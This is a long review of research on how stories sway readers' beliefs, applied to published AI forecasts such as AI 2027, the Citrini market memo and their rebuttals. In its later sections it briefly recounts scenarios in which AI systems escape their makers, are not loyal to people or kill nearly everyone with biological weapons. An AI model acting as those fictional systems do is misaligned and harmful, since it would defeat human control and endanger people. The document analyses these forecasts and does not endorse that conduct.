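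*Overcoming resistance through narratives* (Ratcliff and Sun, 2020) combined 15 effect sizes from nine experiments that compared stories with other messages. It measured resistance, which includes counterarguing, anger, dismissing the message and feeling pushed around. Stories met with less resistance, by 0.21 standard deviations. This means a randomly chosen reader of a story would be less resistant than a randomly chosen reader of another message about 56% of the time, where no effect would give 50%. In a separate analysis of 63 effect sizes from 25 studies, more absorbed people resisted less, but the correlation was only −0.13, which accounts for less than 2% of the differences in resistance. On average, then, more absorbed readers are less critical, but the relationship is weak.

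*Long-term Persuasive Effects in Narrative Communication Research* (Oschatz and Marker, 2020) examines whether stories persuade more than other messages, and for how long. It covers 14 studies that compared a single story with a single non-story message, such as a brochure, and measured the effect both immediately and after a delay of between one day and six months. Overall, stories were more persuasive by 0.14 standard deviations immediately and 0.16 after the delay. The table shows each outcome separately, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

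| Outcome | Story's advantage at once | Story's advantage later |
|---|---|---|
| Attitudes | 0.17 (0.04 to 0.30) | 0.19 (0.02 to 0.36) |
| Intentions | 0.16 (0.07 to 0.26) | 0.13 (0.04 to 0.23) |
| Behaviour | – | 0.15 (0.01 to 0.28) |
| Beliefs | 0.02 (−0.12 to 0.17) | 0.11 (−0.11 to 0.34) |

A story can change a reader's attitude, which is whether they are for or against something, without changing their probability estimate, which is a belief. Suppose two people who both think a dam has a 10% chance of bursting read a vivid account of it happening. One now says 30%. The other still says 10% but has begun to care about the people downstream and wants the town to pay for repairs. A researcher who measured support for repairs would find that the story had persuaded both of them, but only the first has an estimate that might need correcting. If the second reader lists objections and cuts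 the 10% to 5%, they are correcting an estimate that the story didn't change.

The evidence that stories persuade therefore doesn't settle whether they inflate probability estimates. The studies compared stories with other messages that argued for the same conclusion, so stories and brochures may both have changed beliefs by a similar amount. The intervals are also wide. If people's probability estimates had a standard deviation of 25 points, the later result would be compatible with a story leaving them anywhere from three points lower to more than eight points higher than a brochure would. Only five or six studies measured beliefs, and all but two of the 14 studies concerned health.

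Oschatz and Marker also estimated that absorption accounted for 0.01 of the roughly 0.14 immediate advantage, and they could not detect any contribution from it after a delay. They warn that the estimate is rough because few studies measured absorption.

### One story and three audiences

Xu, Winett and Niederdeppe (2021), in *Evidence of Heterogeneity in the Direction and Magnitude of Narrative Effects*, mention an earlier analysis of health messages in which stories were slightly more persuasive than plain messages on average (a correlation of 0.06). The likely range for a new experiment was −0.11 to 0.24, so one more study could easily find that the plain message worked better.

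Xu and colleagues then showed how this can happen with a single text. Some people in each of three groups of Americans read the same 671-word story about Alisha and Jason, two working parents in Denver who struggle to find affordable childcare. The story included an argument for policies that would help. Other people in each group read a 521-word argument for the same policies without the characters. Everyone rated their absorption and counterarguing on scales from 1 to 7.

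| Group | Absorption, story and argument | Counterarguing, story and argument |
|---|---|---|
| 1,747 adults, chosen to resemble the population | 5.07 and 5.21 | 3.05 and 2.83 |
| 297 state legislators | 4.81 and 4.82 | 3.45 and 2.93 |
| 500 adults from a website for paid research participants | 5.30 and 4.95 | 2.63 and 2.73 |

Only the third group became more absorbed in the story than in the argument, and even in that group, counterarguing did not reliably differ between the two. The other two groups raised more objections to the story than to the argument. Many experiments on stories recruit students or people much like the third group, so the averages in the literature may partly reflect who usually takes part.

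In the first group, the story provoked more objections than the argument did, but it still did more to win over people who had opposed the policies. Among the legislators it backfired, apparently because Republicans who already opposed the policies became less willing to act. Legislators were debating childcare in every state at the time, so they had objections ready. A specialist reading a scenario about their own field may have them ready too.

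The comparison has weaknesses. The researchers left out anyone who spent less than 20 seconds on a text, which removed about a third of the first group but only 5% of the last. In addition, the third group took part in May 2020, after the pandemic had closed many childcare centres. Xu and colleagues think differences between the audiences are the most likely explanation, but they could not identify which ones.

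Xu and colleagues' story takes a minute or two to read. Much of the research on health uses brief personal testimonials, and research on advertising uses single pages or short commercials. Green and Brock's story is longer, at nine pages, but it describes something that had already happened. They asked whether readers drew a general lesson from it, for instance that malls are unsafe. They didn't ask how likely the events in the story were to occur, which is the question a forecast raises.

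A long scenario gives readers more time to be drawn in, but also more chances to put it down and think, so length could either increase or reduce its influence. A scenario about ministries and companies may have hardly any characters to care about. Green and Appel report that readers accept general claims from a story more readily than details tied to its setting. Readers of the story about the finance minister may therefore forget the March resignation but still believe that leaked budgets bring down governments. A correction aimed at the exact sequence of events would not address that belief.

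### Before, during or after reading

Warnings before reading had mixed results in the experiments that Green and Appel review. Marsh and Fazio warned readers that a story might contain errors, such as that St Petersburg is the capital of Russia, but readers still repeated the errors in a later test. Strange and Leung told readers that a story about a school dropout did not describe a typical case, but it still affected their beliefs about why students drop out. Some published AI scenarios carry similar disclaimers, which advise readers to be careful without specifying what to be careful about.

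A different kind of warning did have an effect. An advertisement in story form worked less well when people learned that it was trying to persuade them. They were less absorbed and more likely to find it corny. But corniness has no bearing on whether a forecast is right, so a reader warned this way may mark down a good forecast as readily as a bad one. By contrast, readers who saw a positive review beforehand became more absorbed than those who saw a negative review or none, so a friend's praise for a scenario may also make a reader more absorbed in it.

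Writing down an estimate of the outcome before reading a story is more useful than trying to resist its influence. Suppose someone gives the government a 40% chance of falling this year, then reads the story about the finance minister and raises the chance to 60%. That moves the odds from 0.67 to 1.5, which is justified only if the story contained evidence 2.25 times as likely to appear when the government is about to fall as when it isn't. News of a real leak might be that strong, but a well-written scene in the cabinet room is no evidence at all. The first estimate gives the reader a figure that the story hasn't influenced, though they may still have reason to revise it if the story describes a way of falling they had overlooked. No experiment described here tested this habit.

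Distracting people from a story reliably reduces their absorption in it. Besides the search for hard words, experimenters have had viewers attend to the colours in a film, played them other people's videos in the background, or had readers count digits at the bottom of the screen. These tasks all leave people with a poorer grasp of the story, and none involves criticising it. Interruptions by a critic might work no better. Wang and Calder found that an advertisement worked less well when it interrupted an absorbing story, but that people liked the product more when the advertisement followed one. An objection in a footnote may annoy readers less than an advertisement because it is about the story, but readers could still be somewhat impatient with it.

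Absorption may help readers estimate conditional probabilities. If Yudkowsky is right that people struggle to imagine the earlier steps having happened, an absorbed reader has an advantage because they are already imagining them. A reader could stop at the end of each chapter, while the earlier events are still vivid, and write down how likely the next step is given those events. But that vividness may also inflate the estimate. An experiment could test which effect is larger by comparing estimates made during and after reading with known results.

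Discrediting a story after people have read it does not undo its effect on their beliefs. Green and Donahue told people who had finished a story that it was false, either because the author had lied or because of a publishing mistake. People thought less of the lying author, but in every version their beliefs were still closer to the story than those of people who had not read it. They were given nothing to replace the story with. Multiplying the probabilities of a scenario's steps, or listing other ways things could go, does give readers a replacement, so the study doesn't show whether those techniques work after reading.

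A story may keep influencing a reader's beliefs just after they finish it. In experiments by Hamby and colleagues, absorption affected beliefs partly through agreeing memories that the story called up. Someone who has just read about a government falling will think of other governments that fell. They could deliberately recall governments that survived a leak or a walkout.

Correcting an estimate once, on the day of reading, may not be enough. Green and Appel cite Appel and Richter's (2007) study of fiction's long-term influence on beliefs for a sleeper effect, in which a message becomes more persuasive with time. Oschatz and Marker did not find that the gap in persuasiveness between stories and other messages grew, but it lasted over periods averaging two months. A reader who lowered their estimate can check a month later whether it has risen again.

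Readers can try to reduce a story's influence by listing its steps, without scenes or characters, before estimating how likely they are. This should make gaps between the steps easier to see, but it won't expose a false claim within a step. When Fazio and colleagues put false facts into either stories or lists, people were more likely to repeat the ones from the lists, and how absorbed they had been in the stories made no difference.

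## Can a critic's retelling undo the effect of the first story?

A discredited story may have kept its influence on Green and Donahue's readers because they had nothing to replace it with. A red-team retelling supplies a replacement. The critic keeps the starting point and the characters, changes one link in the chain of events, and works out what would follow.

In a critic's version of the story about the finance minister, the minister still resigns in March over the leaked budget. But the small coalition partner has just seen a poll in which it loses half its seats, so it stays in the coalition in April, and the government survives the confidence vote in May.

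A list of objections might include "the coalition partner could stay", but readers would have to imagine what happens next, and the original would remain their only complete story. Independent scenarios give them several, but one might include a recession and another a new party leader, so readers can't trace the different endings to any single assumption.

Changing only one link also simplifies the arithmetic, because the two versions share an opening and a reader can compare them without knowing how likely it is. Suppose that once the minister has resigned, the partner has a 30% chance of walking out, and the government then has a 70% chance of losing the vote. The rest of the original story has a 21% chance. If the partner stays, which has a 70% chance, the government has a 90% chance of surviving the vote, so the rest of the retelling has a 63% chance. The retelling is therefore three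 times as likely as the original. The remaining 16% covers outcomes that match neither version.

### Two stories that contradict each other

*What if two involving stories contradict each other* (Komori, 2019) came close to testing this kind of sequence. In a web survey, 840 people read texts for or against a position on social issues, some written as stories and some as arguments, and reported their attitudes. Two weeks later they read a text for the opposite side of the same issue and reported their attitudes again.

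How much people's attitudes changed depended on their transportability, meaning how easily they become absorbed in stories. Their involvement in the text they were reading mediated this link. Komori's abstract doesn't include the direction of the link, but either direction would be a problem for a critic. If easily absorbed people keep their first attitude, a retelling works worst on the readers the original influenced most. If they move towards whatever they read last, their opinion depends on the order in which they happen to find the two versions.

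Some people read the supporting text first and others read the opposing text first, so the design could show whether the first or the last text has more influence. The abstract reports no order effect and doesn't identify any issues on which the first attitude survived. A critic therefore can't tell from the experiment whether a second story cancels the first.

Komori's study suggests that stories and arguments engage different people. Readers' involvement in a story depended on their transportability (how easily they become absorbed in stories), while their involvement in an argument depended on how much the issue mattered to them. A critic who replies to a gripping scenario with a dry argument may mostly reach people who already care about the subject. But the study measured attitudes, not probability estimates.

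### Corrections as stories or as plain facts

*You don't have to tell a story!* (Ecker, Butler and Hamby, 2020) directly tested whether a correction should itself be a story, in three preregistered experiments with 2,279 adults in the United States.

In the first experiment, 770 people read four invented news reports, each made up of two articles. In one report, people first read that arsonists had started a wildfire. In the second article, some read a correction that an investigation had found that a rotten power pole had fallen and its line had started the fire. Others read the same correction as a story about a fire chief who inspected the scene, noticed the rot and worked out what had happened. For comparison, each person also read one report with no correction and one that never contained the false claim. Either one minute or two days later, they answered questions that measured how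 far they still relied on the false claim, such as whether a headline about a deliberately lit fire would suit the report.

The two kinds of correction worked equally well. When people answered at once, the results were 12 times as likely if the format made no difference as if it did. When they answered after two days, the results were 18 times as likely. Both kinds removed most of the false claim's influence, but people still relied on it slightly more than if they had never read it. The corrections also became somewhat less effective over the two days.

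In the second experiment, 776 people read corrections of common misconceptions, such as the belief that stress causes stomach ulcers. For ulcers, the plain version gave the evidence that a bacterium is the main cause, and the story version described a scientist who drank a broth containing the bacterium to prove it. Both versions reduced belief in the misconceptions by about the same amount.

Stories tend to meet slightly less resistance, so they might still have an advantage with people who don't want to hear the correction. To test this, Ecker and colleagues recruited 733 political conservatives for their third experiment and corrected two claims likely to appeal to them, including that everyone should eat red meat. The story version again reduced belief no more than the plain one. The plain version did slightly better on one measure after two days, but readers in a pilot study had also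 found it slightly more informative.

Both versions explained what had really caused the fire or the ulcers. Earlier research had found that corrections work better when they give an alternative cause, and Ecker and colleagues kept that information the same in both formats. A retelling may therefore work better than a bare denial because it describes what could happen instead, but a plain paragraph with the same content might work just as well. The experiments can't rule out an advantage for stories outside the laboratory, because the participants were paid to read everything, whereas other readers may finish a story but give up on a factual correction.

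Correcting a forecast differs from correcting a news report. The wildfire in the news report had one cause, so any remaining belief in arson was a mistake. A critic who retells a forecast usually shows only that events could go another way, so readers should often still give the original some probability. A retelling that lowers a reader's probability for the original from 60% to 2% may therefore have overcorrected.

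### When the versions add up to more than 100%

A retelling is also a detailed, coherent scenario, so plausibility bias applies to it too. Someone might give the original a 60% chance and, after reading the critic's version, give that one 55%. The two versions contradict each other at the changed link, so their probabilities can't add up to more than 100%, but here they total 115%. The reader has overrated the retelling without lowering the original's probability enough.

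Readers can check for this mistake by writing down separate probabilities for the original, the retelling and neither, and making sure they add up to 100%.

The original story and the critic's retelling both need the same opening to happen. Suppose a critic changes the sixth step of a ten-step story in which each of the other steps has a 90% chance, given the earlier ones. The table gives the calculation, assuming that the changed step is half as likely as the original.

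| | Original | Retelling |
|---|---|---|
| Shared opening (five steps) | 59% | 59% |
| Sixth step, given the opening | 60% | 30% |
| Last four steps, given the sixth | 66% | 66% |
| Whole version | 23% | 12% |

The two versions together have a 35% chance, which leaves 65% for neither. Readers are likely to underestimate that 65%. When Fischhoff and colleagues removed main branches from a diagram of reasons why a car won't start, people hardly raised their estimate for "all other problems". Two vivid versions of the future may likewise lead readers to neglect the other possibilities.

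The check can't detect every error. Probabilities of 50%, 45% and 5% add up to 100%, but in this example they overrate both stories.

The chance of disaster also depends on the futures that match neither version. Suppose the original ends in disaster and the retelling doesn't. A reader who weighs only the two versions will put the chance of disaster at two in three. If disaster also happens in 20% of the futures that match neither, the correct figure is about 36%, with 23% coming from the original story and 13% from those other futures.

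### Two replies to AI scenarios

In one ending of *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published in April 2025, an AI system called Consensus-1 kills nearly everyone with biological weapons that spread unnoticed. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, replied that July in *My response to AI 2027* (Vitalik, 2025). He expects slower progress than the scenario's writers do, but he accepted their pace and instead challenged the assumption that the leading AI system becomes enormously powerful while everyone else's ability to defend themselves stays about the same. Buterin argued that this doesn't fit the scenario's own world, which can cure cancer and ageing by 2029.

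He then estimated that cleaner air might cut the spread of an airborne disease by a factor of four, immediate detection of infections by three, and stronger immune defences by 1.5. Together these would cut spread by a factor of 18, so a disease that each infected person would otherwise pass to 15 others would reach fewer than one and die out. But errors in a critic's estimates can compound too. If each factor were a third smaller, the total would be about five, and each person would still infect nearly three others.

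Buterin lists three conditions for such defences to work. Consensus-1 must not control local security, be able to hack everyone's defences at once, or be able to persuade people that they don't need any. He argues that software developers with capable AI tools could remove security flaws before release, and that people could have their own AI systems to help them resist manipulation. If each condition had a 60% chance given the ones before, the chance of all three holding would be about 22%. But he also thinks defenders needn't win outright, because a good chance of partial failure might deter an attack.

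Kokotajlo answered in the comments on *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, 2025), a discussion on LessWrong. He conceded that real events would probably be messier than the attack in the scenario, which its writers had kept simple partly to save space. His main objection was that in this ending nobody learns to make AI systems loyal, so the trustworthy defensive systems that Buterin describes wouldn't exist. Strengthening the defenders would therefore mean changing an earlier part of the story as well. Another commenter, Tom Davidson, was more hopeful about a world in which one company does build a trustworthy system, because building physical infrastructure takes years and a six-month lag behind the leader need not be fatal.

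Kokotajlo also challenged Buterin to write a full alternative, with a page on preparations, a page on the branching point and up to three pages on events until about 2035. He predicted that writing it would expose problems, such as who would build the defensive tools and whether the builders would finish before hostile AI systems interfered. A writer can leave such questions open in an essay but has to answer them in a retelling. One reader took up the challenge in *Shanzson AI 2027 Timeline*, which its author calls a "Vitalik-inspired version" of the scenario. Even a version with no gaps would show only that the better ending is possible.

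Citadel Securities, a large trading firm, used the story form much more briefly. In February 2026 Citrini Research, an investment research firm, published a memo written as if in June 2028, after AI has displaced office workers and shares have fallen 38%. Two days later, Citadel Securities' *The 2026 Global Intelligence Crisis* (2026) opened with "The year is 2026" and an unemployment rate of 4.28%. The rest was mostly data and economic argument.

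Job advertisements for software engineers had risen 11% in a year, and the share of people using AI at work every day was stable. These facts are easy to check, but they describe the present, and the memo predicted a crisis two years away. Suppose a reader gives the crisis a 10% chance and thinks that job advertisements would be rising at this point in 80% of futures without a crisis and 50% of futures with one. The 11% rise should then lower their estimate only to about 6.5%.

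The economic arguments bear more directly on 2028. If automation spread quickly, demand for computing would push up its price until people became cheaper for some tasks. Total spending also can't collapse while production rises, because someone must be buying the extra output. But wages could still stagnate. *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the technology analyst Paul Kedrosky pointed to the "Engels' pause", when British wages stagnated during early industrialisation even though output per person grew.

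Citadel Securities ends by listing five conditions for a lasting fall in demand: much faster adoption, almost complete replacement of workers, no government response, little new investment and unlimited growth in computing. A reader who multiplies five small probabilities will get almost zero, but should first ask whether each condition has to hold in full. For example, a weak government response, rather than none, might be enough for a serious recession.

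Buterin's essay is closer to a red-team retelling, because readers can see which assumption he changed and what follows from it. The Citadel rebuttal doesn't identify a point where events would diverge from the memo. It casts doubt on many parts of the memo but only sketches an alternative, in which AI perhaps does just enough to offset drags on growth such as an ageing population.

Nobody appears to have measured how either reply changed readers' estimates. The comments on LessWrong come from people who chose to join the discussion, including the scenario's lead author. There is more evidence about the effect of the Citrini memo itself. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn't Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggests the memo may have helped cause that week's fall in the market, and Lichtenberg describes readers as divided over it. Later share prices can't isolate the rebuttal's effect,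 because they also respond to other news. They are also a poor measure of belief, since an investor who thinks the memo is nonsense may still sell if they expect others to take it seriously.

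## How do published AI scenarios state their uncertainty, and do readers notice?

A critic's retelling usually appears after the original story has influenced readers. Writers can warn readers sooner by stating their doubts in the scenario itself, and most writers of well-known AI scenarios do. Readers need to know how likely the writers think the exact path is and how likely they think the outcome is, but few warnings cover both.

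### The kinds of signal

The simplest way to signal uncertainty is an opening disclaimer. Citrini Research began its memo about a crisis in 2028 by calling it "a scenario, not a prediction", as quoted in OODA Loop's *THE 2028 GLOBAL INTELLIGENCE CRISIS*. Readers can infer that the writers don't expect events to unfold exactly as described, but not whether they think the chance of such a crisis is 2% or 40%.

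A stated probability is more useful, but writers tend to give one for a single element rather than the whole story. In AXRP's podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, recalls giving perhaps 10% or 20% to the particular goals that its AI systems develop. Lifland says any specific guess would have been unlikely, but the story needed one.

Writers can also give a story more than one ending, or put their doubts and calculations in footnotes and supplements. Some tell readers that they are less confident about later events. AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* says in a box that its forecast is much better grounded up to the end of 2026 than afterwards. The project's *About Us* page gives April 2027 as the last point in the story that feels "anywhere close to a robust prediction".

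The label given to a whole scenario also signals how uncertain it is, though writers and critics often choose different labels. The psychologist Gary Marcus calls *AI 2027* a work of fiction, and Fortune (2026) described the Citrini memo as financial fiction, while the memo's preface denies that it is "AI doomer fan-fiction". Kokotajlo, *AI 2027*'s lead author, says that most fiction aims to entertain or to prove a point, whereas he was trying to guess what would happen. The label matters because someone who regards a scenario as fiction may dismiss its outcome along with its plot.

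Published AI scenarios differ in form and in the futures they describe. *What failure looks like* (2019), by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, describes how people could lose control to AI systems without a sudden takeover. *Situational Awareness* (2024), by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, argues that AI could plausibly do the work of an AI researcher by 2027. *How AI Might Take Over in 2 Years* (2025) is a short story by Joshua Clymer, another safety researcher. Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) includes a story about an AI system called Sable that escapes its makers and wipes out humanity. In the newest of these works, AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, the United States and China delay superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best people at every cognitive task.

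| Work | How its writers present the story | Dates and probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano, 2019 | A more realistic picture of failure than the usual one | None |
| Aschenbrenner, 2024 | An argument from trends | 2027 "plausible"; ranges for the growth of computing |
| Clymer, February 2025 | A nightmare, faster than he expects | About two years; no probability |
| *AI 2027*, April 2025 | A best guess, one of many futures | 2027 as the likeliest year; distributions in the supplements |
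| Yudkowsky and Soares, September 2025 | An invented path to an ending they consider nearly certain if anyone builds such AI | No date |
| Citrini memo, February 2026 | A scenario, not a prediction | June 2028; the author later said 10–15% |
| *AI 2040*, July 2026 | A recommendation, not a prediction | 2040, or 2030 if governments don't act |

Clymer, Yudkowsky and Soares all say their plots are not predictions, but for different reasons. Clymer doubts that AI will progress as fast or be as hard to control as in his story. In their book, Yudkowsky and Soares doubt only the route to the ending. A reader who remembers "it's not a prediction" from either work should ask whether the doubt extends to the ending.

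The same organisation used the year in the title *AI 2027* to mean the most likely date, and the year in *AI 2040* to mean a target. Someone who sees only the titles could conclude that the group has pushed its forecast back by 13 years. Scott Alexander, the blogger who helped write *AI 2027*, tried to prevent this by calling the new scenario a wish list in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). Axios' *First look* (2026) described it as a prescription for slowing down, so at least one news story did not present it as a forecast.

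Some groups publish several scenarios without singling one out, which makes it harder to mistake any one of them for the forecast. CFG, a European institute, wrote a set of AI scenarios and revised them after structured feedback from outside experts. Readers may still neglect futures outside the set, just as people overlooked the branches missing from the diagram of why a car won't start.

### A title that named the likeliest year

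When work on *AI 2027* began in early 2024, Kokotajlo's median forecast for artificial general intelligence (AGI) was 2027. The group defines AGI as AI that beats top human experts at practically every cognitive task. By February 2025, two months before publication, his median was 2028, and Lifland's was 2031 in April. In *Introducing AI 2027*, posted on Astral Codex Ten at the launch, Alexander explained that the story stayed in 2027 because Kokotajlo still thought that year the most likely, and because changing it would have been annoying. He suggested reading it as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning that things would move at least that fast in about one case out of five.

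The mode comes before the median when the chances peak early and then tail off slowly. Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 5% chance of happening in 2026, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028 and 15% in 2029, and spreads the remaining 45% thinly over later years. The mode is 2027, but the median is 2029, when the running total passes 50%. The forecaster gives a 75% chance that the event happens after 2027.

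Within days of the launch, Max Harms wrote in MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027*, which gives his own views and not the institute's, that as far as he knew, nobody on the project expected things to go as fast as they do in the story. He blamed the method of repeatedly imagining the most plausible next step, which he compared to how people underestimate the time building work will take. Wars, tariffs and scandals interrupt real history, and he thought such events could slow AI down more than others could speed it up. He put the most likely single story at the end of 2027 and the median at around 2030 or 2031.

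Lifland describes the same problem from the writers' side. If something extraordinary has a 3% chance of happening each month, a writer who picks the likeliest event every time will always leave it out. Over the 33 months from April 2025 to the end of 2027, the chance of at least one such event is 63%:

1 − 0.97³³ = 0.63

The story is therefore too smooth, even though each month is the most likely version of that month. Adding a particular war or scandal would make the story more realistic overall, but its exact sequence of events less probable. Lifland now thinks the team should perhaps have included more upheaval, but he notes that critics would then have focused on whichever event it chose.

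The writers had mentioned their later median estimates, but mostly in footnotes. In November 2025 they added a paragraph to the foreword to say that 2027 had been their "modal (most likely) year" and that their medians were somewhat later.

News outlets still misreported the forecasts a few weeks later, when the group released a new forecasting model. In AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (January 2026), Lifland lists mistakes in the *Guardian*, the *Independent*, the *Washington Post* and other outlets. Some articles implied that the team had been confident about 2027. Several compared the old mode with a new median, or with the new model's output at median settings, which exaggerated how far the forecast had moved.

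| AGI forecast | April 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's median | 2028 | End of 2030 |
| Lifland's median | 2031 | Start of 2035 |

Kokotajlo's median slipped by about two and a half years if "2028" means the middle of that year, as in the post. Measured from the 2027 in the title, it slipped by about three and a half. According to AXRP, his mode moved less, to around 2028 or 2029, and he still gave AGI about a 20% chance of arriving by the end of 2027. The group has since published another update, so the January figures are not its latest.

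Lifland admits that the mistake was easy to make, because the team had not prominently displayed the old medians or the new mode. He is less forgiving of journalists who reported the results on the new model's website as Kokotajlo's. The graphs used Lifland's settings, and a note beside them attributed the results to him. The team responded by showing Kokotajlo's settings by default, which seems wiser than adding a second note, since even professional readers had missed the first.

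Readers who know what a median is can still go wrong by subtracting one from another. Lifland's median for an AI system that fully automates coding was 2032 when he gave the interview, and his median for AGI was about 2035. A reader who subtracts would conclude that he expects about three years between them, but his median for the gap is only about 1.25 years. For example, suppose each of two stages takes 1, 2 or 12 years with equal probability. The median for either stage is 2 years, so adding the medians gives 4. The nine equally likely totals are 2, 3, 3, 4, 13, 13, 14, 14 and 24 years, so the median for both stages together is 13. The combined median is much higher because a slow result at either stage is enough to make the total long.

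### Two endings, five supplements and a rewrite

*AI 2027* has two endings. In the race ending, which the writers drafted first, companies press on despite warning signs and AI systems eventually kill nearly everyone. The writers then added an ending in which the leading company slows down and humanity survives, partly because they worried that a single ending would make them look more certain than they were.

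When a scenario splits into two endings, readers learn that the writers consider both possible, but not how likely each one is. Lifland's interviewer described the race ending as the one the writers thought more likely, and Lifland didn't object, but readers may assume the two are equally likely. The team had tried for some time to write a good ending that didn't depend on solving the technical problem in a few months, but couldn't make the politics believable. Harms thought the slowdown ending contained "a lot of wildly optimistic miracles".

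The fork also comes late, near the end of 2027, so both endings share the timing of the single path before it. The branches therefore reflect uncertainty about how people would respond to dangerous AI, but not about when it would arrive, which is what the title made readers remember.

Most of the doubt about timing in AI 2027 is in its supplements, which cover computing power, timelines, the speed of progress after AI automates coding, the goals AI systems might have, and security. Scott Alexander complained in Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* that many people seemed to have missed them, although they turn the scenario from a "cool story" into a researched argument.

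Those who did read the supplements might have overestimated their role. Lifland says the story used the computing forecast almost directly, but the forecasts of timelines and speed mainly explained the team's reasoning. Shifting the story by a year, or making progress twice as fast or slow, would have required a lot of rewriting, so the team made few changes. Readers therefore can't assume that the date of an event in the story matches the central estimate in the related supplement.

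In a box about fading confidence, AI 2027 warns that the climb from AI that can do most of a research engineer's job to AI that surpasses everyone at everything could go up to five times faster or slower than in the story. The climb takes about a year in the story, so the range runs from about ten weeks to five years. The chapters get more detailed after this warning. Those for 2025 and 2026 each cover several months, while 2027 proceeds month by month, which is reasonable because more happens that year. As a result, the most vivid and precisely dated part of the story is the part the writers trusted least.

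Alexander made the text more enjoyable to read. The site jokes that the fun parts are his "and the boring parts are ours", and Lifland thinks Alexander's rewriting of several drafts was probably a very large part of the scenario's success. Kokotajlo says the events were the team's best guess and that Alexander made them more entertaining. If so, the rewriting didn't change how likely the story was, but it may have made the story seem more likely. Nobody published a plain version for comparison, so the size of any such effect is unknown.

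### Does a concrete story invite concrete criticism?

In *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, Marcus objected that the writers gave no likelihood for their scenario or for any alternative. The scenario reminded him of the Linda problem. He also complained that graphs, citations and credentials made a thriller look like science, and he thanked a novelist for helping him identify its literary techniques.

Marcus then estimated the likelihood himself. He supposed that the story needs eight independent breakthroughs or decisions, each with a 5% chance, and multiplied the chances to get about 4 in 100 billion. This looks like the multiple-stage fallacy, since a breakthrough that made AI much better at research would make the next ones more likely. Marcus also says that a missed step would push the timeline back, so the same ending could still happen later.

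Marcus's stronger argument is based on the writers' supplement, which gives three forecasts for when AI will outperform the best human programmers. All three allow for a date well after 2027, possibly after 2050, and by his reading only one gives 2027 as much as a 50% chance. So the writers did publish likelihoods for one milestone in the supplement, but he thinks nobody would guess them from the main text.

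In an interview for jasmi.news' *forecasts vs. fiction (ft. daniel kokotajlo)*, the journalist Jasmine Sun asked Kokotajlo whether the scenario format creates an illusion of certainty. He said yes, and that the probability of literally this scenario is "extremely small", though he still expects reality to resemble it in broad outline. He said people sometimes take the team to be more confident than it is, but most don't seem to. His impression came from conversations with people who had probably read more than the title.

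The team's main defence is that a dated story gives critics something specific to disagree with and lets everyone check years later who was right, which a vague forecast does not. The *About Us* page offered $100 for finding an error, at least $250 for changing the team's mind on an important forecast, and $2,500 for a good alternative scenario. Kokotajlo adds that writers learn from working through a story step by step. In one of the team's war games, somebody proposed using advanced AI to build reliable lie detectors, which could make treaties far easier to verify. The president in the game also used them to test people's loyalty, which led to a coup and a countercoup.

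The critics titotal and Peter Johnson found faults in the timelines model. In July 2025, Lifland moved his median from 2031 to 2033, partly because of corrections to the model.

Critics can answer that this exchange hardly needed a story, because the faults were in the numerical supplement, which the team could have published alone. Unlike the supplement, the story was meant to attract other stories, but Kokotajlo counted only about 15 entries in the contest, mostly poor. Lifland was also disappointed by how little high-quality work built on the scenario, given the attention it got. Sun reports a further complaint that the format hides how much people can still influence events, which errata and bounties would not fix.

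Scenario writers and their critics agree that vividness affects readers. Lifland says a scenario feels "more pressing or real" than an abstract argument and that people are more likely to read it to the end. He considers this an advantage, and it may be one for readers who had never thought about the subject. Marcus's complaint is that vividness would have the same effect if the forecast were wrong.

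### The Citrini memo and the stock market

Citrini Research published its memo on Sunday, 22 February 2026. The next day, many of the companies it mentioned lost value. IBM fell 13%, its biggest one-day drop since 2000, according to The Edge Singapore. DoorDash, American Express, KKR and Blackstone each lost at least 6%, and Uber, Mastercard and Visa at least 4%. *The Dow Dropped 800 Points* (Small, 2026) reports that the software firms Datadog, CrowdStrike and Zscaler each fell more than 9%.

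Readers noticed the Citrini memo's disclaimer. City AM's *Citrini Research report rattles markets as AI fears deepen tech sell-off* quoted it and reported that the memo had still spread across trading desks. Michael O'Rourke, a market strategist quoted by DigitalToday, was amazed that a market that had barely reacted to real bad news was in turmoil over "literally a piece of fiction".

Investors had more than the memo on their minds. Small and City AM both mention uncertainty about trade policy, and City AM points to an AI tool that Anthropic had released earlier in the month. Nassim Taleb, who writes about rare and extreme events, warned the same day of possible bankruptcies among software companies. Sosnick (2026) wrote *Mr. Market's Malign Mood* around midday for the broker Interactive Brokers. He wrote only that the memo was "said to be" the immediate cause, and noted that the main US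 share index opened flat and rose briefly before it fell. The memo had been public since the day before, so investors either took a while to react to it or were reacting partly to something else.

Selling shares after reading the memo may have been reasonable. Suppose investors had given its crisis a 5% chance and raised that to 10% after reading it, and that shares would lose 38% in the crisis, as in the memo, and nothing otherwise. Share prices should then fall by about 2%, even though investors still think the crisis is unlikely. One fund manager, Thomas George, told DigitalToday that the concerns were real even if the worst case never came, and that shareholders' conviction would be shaken.

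The same reasoning can't easily explain the largest falls. If the crisis would halve IBM's value, investors would have had to raise their probability of the crisis from 5% to about 30% to justify a 13% drop. They may have expected IBM to lose more than half its value, or thought the crisis more likely than the memo's author did, but it seems likely that much of the fall had other causes.

Its author, James van Geelen, said afterwards that the reaction had surprised him. According to a summary of the podcast Odd Lots' *James van Geelen on His Viral AI Doom Scenario* (2026), he gave the scenario a probability of 10–15%. The preface had mentioned only "potential left tail risks", investors' jargon for rare and very bad outcomes, so readers didn't get a number until five days after publication. TheStreet Pro quotes Citrini as repeating on social media that the memo was a scenario while insisting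 that it was "rigorously constructed". A scenario can be rigorously constructed, but saying so invites readers to give the outcome some weight, and without a probability they couldn't know how much.

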